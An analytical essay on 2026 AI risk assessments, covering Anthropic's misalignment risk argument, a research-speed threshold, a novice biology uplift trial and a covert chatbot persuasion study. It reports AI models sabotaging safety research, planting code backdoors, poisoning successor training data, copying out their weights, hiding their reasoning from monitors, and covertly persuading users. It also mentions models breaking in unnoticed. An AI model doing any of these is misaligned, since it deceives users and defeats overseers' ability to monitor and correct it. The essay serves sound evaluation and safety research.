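The August report's case about misalignment is a chain of claims rather than a test score. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, Model 2, which Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable. Mowshowitz lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, backdoors in code, poisoned training data for later models, and a model copying its weights out of the company. Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. The total risk is then

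risk = Σ *p* · *h* · *u*

where *p* is the probability that each kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on the estimates.

The most important of these estimates may be that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic's tests suggest that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving important things out of their written reasoning, and at disguising their actions. Suppose severe hidden misalignment has a 1% probability and safeguards stop 90% of the harm. The risk is then 0.1% of *h*. If the models can hide their reasoning, the alignment tests and the monitors are both less trustworthy. If the probability is then 5% and safeguards stop only half the harm, the risk is 2.5% of *h*,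 or 25 times as much. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that several of its other claims would then fail.

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low. Mowshowitz agrees that the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now, but he does not agree that safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain pervasive, undetected misalignment. Anthropic had failed for months to notice its models' break-ins. The threat model excludes honest mistakes, although much of the damage in OpenAI's incident was a side effect of what its agents were trying to do. Shevlane and colleagues also left harm from incompetence off their 2023 list, but that exclusion was easier to defend when models mostly answered questions.

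Outside review of this argument was limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their METR review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but made no redactions.

### When the research threshold is a rate of progress

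By February 2026, Anthropic's task-based tests could no longer show much about whether its models could automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that models had saturated most of the autonomy evaluations, scoring too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Anthropic therefore based its case mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In a May review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before replacing researchers.

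Anthropic has since defined its research threshold by the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy that took effect in July sets two conditions. Capabilities must be advancing, or Anthropic must expect them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. AI automation must also be a plausible cause, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing.

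A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Capabilities also depend on computing power, which AI doesn't directly increase, so Cotra estimates that progress in algorithms would have to be two to three times as fast. Researchers need computing for their experiments as well. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally,

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing)

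If computing is fixed and labour has an exponent of 0.5, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because good ideas get harder to find, which is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported informally. Both the model and the survey are rough, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. With an exponent of 0.7, the same two- to threefold speed-up requires only about 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour.

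In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might meet the threshold very soon. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks the company had already met it.

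A threshold like this directly measures the outcome of concern, and it cannot saturate. But it is hard for outsiders to check, because the evidence is a company's internal records, and Anthropic redacted much of it from METR's published assessment. The threshold also gives little warning, because progress has already sped up by the time anyone can measure a doubling.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

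Longer contexts have had less effect on the tests for biological weapons. A model can explain a laboratory technique in a few thousand tokens, and the remaining difficulty may be carrying it out by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could help people do this.

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks resembling the steps used to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The target virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use.

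Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help more with individual steps. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the model group completed the step.

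So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. If access to a model had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated improvement was about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is decent evidence against a dramatic effect on a typical task in 2025, but not against a modest one.

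Context length probably didn't hold these novices back. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks, little more than one full prompt on some models of the time. Participants who used more tokens did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which a beginner would struggle to notice.

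The trial does not show how much a current model would help. Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because newer systems make fewer errors and better-trained users could get more out of them. An agent that checked sequences with software and inspected photographs of each step might also help more than a chatbot that only answers questions. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants practised separate tasks, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the supplies and carry out the whole project alone. A useful follow-up would repeat the trial with late-2026 agents and enough participants to detect a doubling.

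### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Longer contexts and memory seem likely to make AI persuasion more dangerous, since a chatbot could study a user for weeks and choose when to make its case. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* with 3,160 people, who first used a custom chatbot for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was instructed to argue subtly against the user's view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

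The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments may have had no effect on that question.

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. This rarity explains only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. The instructions increased the share of people who encountered a covert argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions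 were also much shorter, with the sentences naming basic income totalling a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

Repetition didn't seem to make the covert arguments more persuasive. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to make them. The third of people with the most predicted openings met 2.4 times as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

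The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of the open conversation, because the researchers measured that effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test on the same platform, an argument in favour of social media lost about 40% of its effect within three weeks. A similar decline here would still leave a large gap. The experiment also covered only one low-profile issue, and it changed the chatbot's instructions but not its training. A company that trained a model to persuade, or pushed a general political slant across thousands of topics, might have more influence, though it would also leave more evidence for auditors to find.

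Tests of open persuasion are much more alarming. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations. The advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. These results fit with those of Velez and colleagues if the hard part of persuasion is getting people to have the conversation. Evaluators should therefore measure both how often persuasive content reaches users, as Velez and colleagues recommend, and how well it persuades them.

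### Where should the effort go?

METR gives priority to long autonomous work. In its November 2025 progress report, it planned to combine its research on autonomy and on automated AI development to develop better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. Cotra considers the evidence of faster research at Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, more important than the attack on Hugging Face. Faster research would also make every other danger on the list arrive sooner.

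Others see more harm in ordinary misuse. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic argues that although commentators pay a lot of attention to AI finding flaws at scale, the risk is more pronounced across the whole attack, where AI lets criminals work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The attackers in its cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Mythos line. A threshold set for extreme harm would miss much of this misuse. If 100,000 fraudsters each stole an extra $5,000 with a chatbot's help, the total would be $500 million. That is far below the hundreds of billions that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind, and no single conversation would look catastrophic.

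Test scores may also fail to predict what happens outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that models have out-persuaded experts in studies without any visible effect of that size on real politics. Persuasion is a rare case in which researchers can compare scores on a loosely defined task with real-world results. If the scores mislead there, they may also mislead for tasks such as research judgement. This concern is fair for short tests with cooperative participants, but weaker for a test in which an agent actually takes over a network.

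Mowshowitz doubts that thresholds bind anyone. He expects a company to rewrite or otherwise ignore a threshold if its model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has crossed no threshold. Anthropic did revise its thresholds for research and for novel weapons between its two reports. Even when a threshold triggers safeguards, its value depends on how well they work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company had to revise its risk rating for known weapons retroactively once it disclosed the gap.

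But the test results evidently do inform decisions about what to release, even if companies don't follow them mechanically. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of what it could do to software, and OpenAI treated Astra as potentially critical before release. Mowshowitz himself thinks both companies' release decisions seem good so far.

It seems better to prioritize dangers by how society would find out about them than by how frightening they are. Fraud and routine hacking leave victims, and developers can study them in their own logs after release, so cheap tests and good monitoring help a lot. It isn't safe to wait for an incident to learn whether a model can survive outside its developer's control or secretly corrupt its successor. The expensive long tests should go to those dangers first. Before seeing the result, developers should set the budget and decide what they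 will do if the model succeeds.
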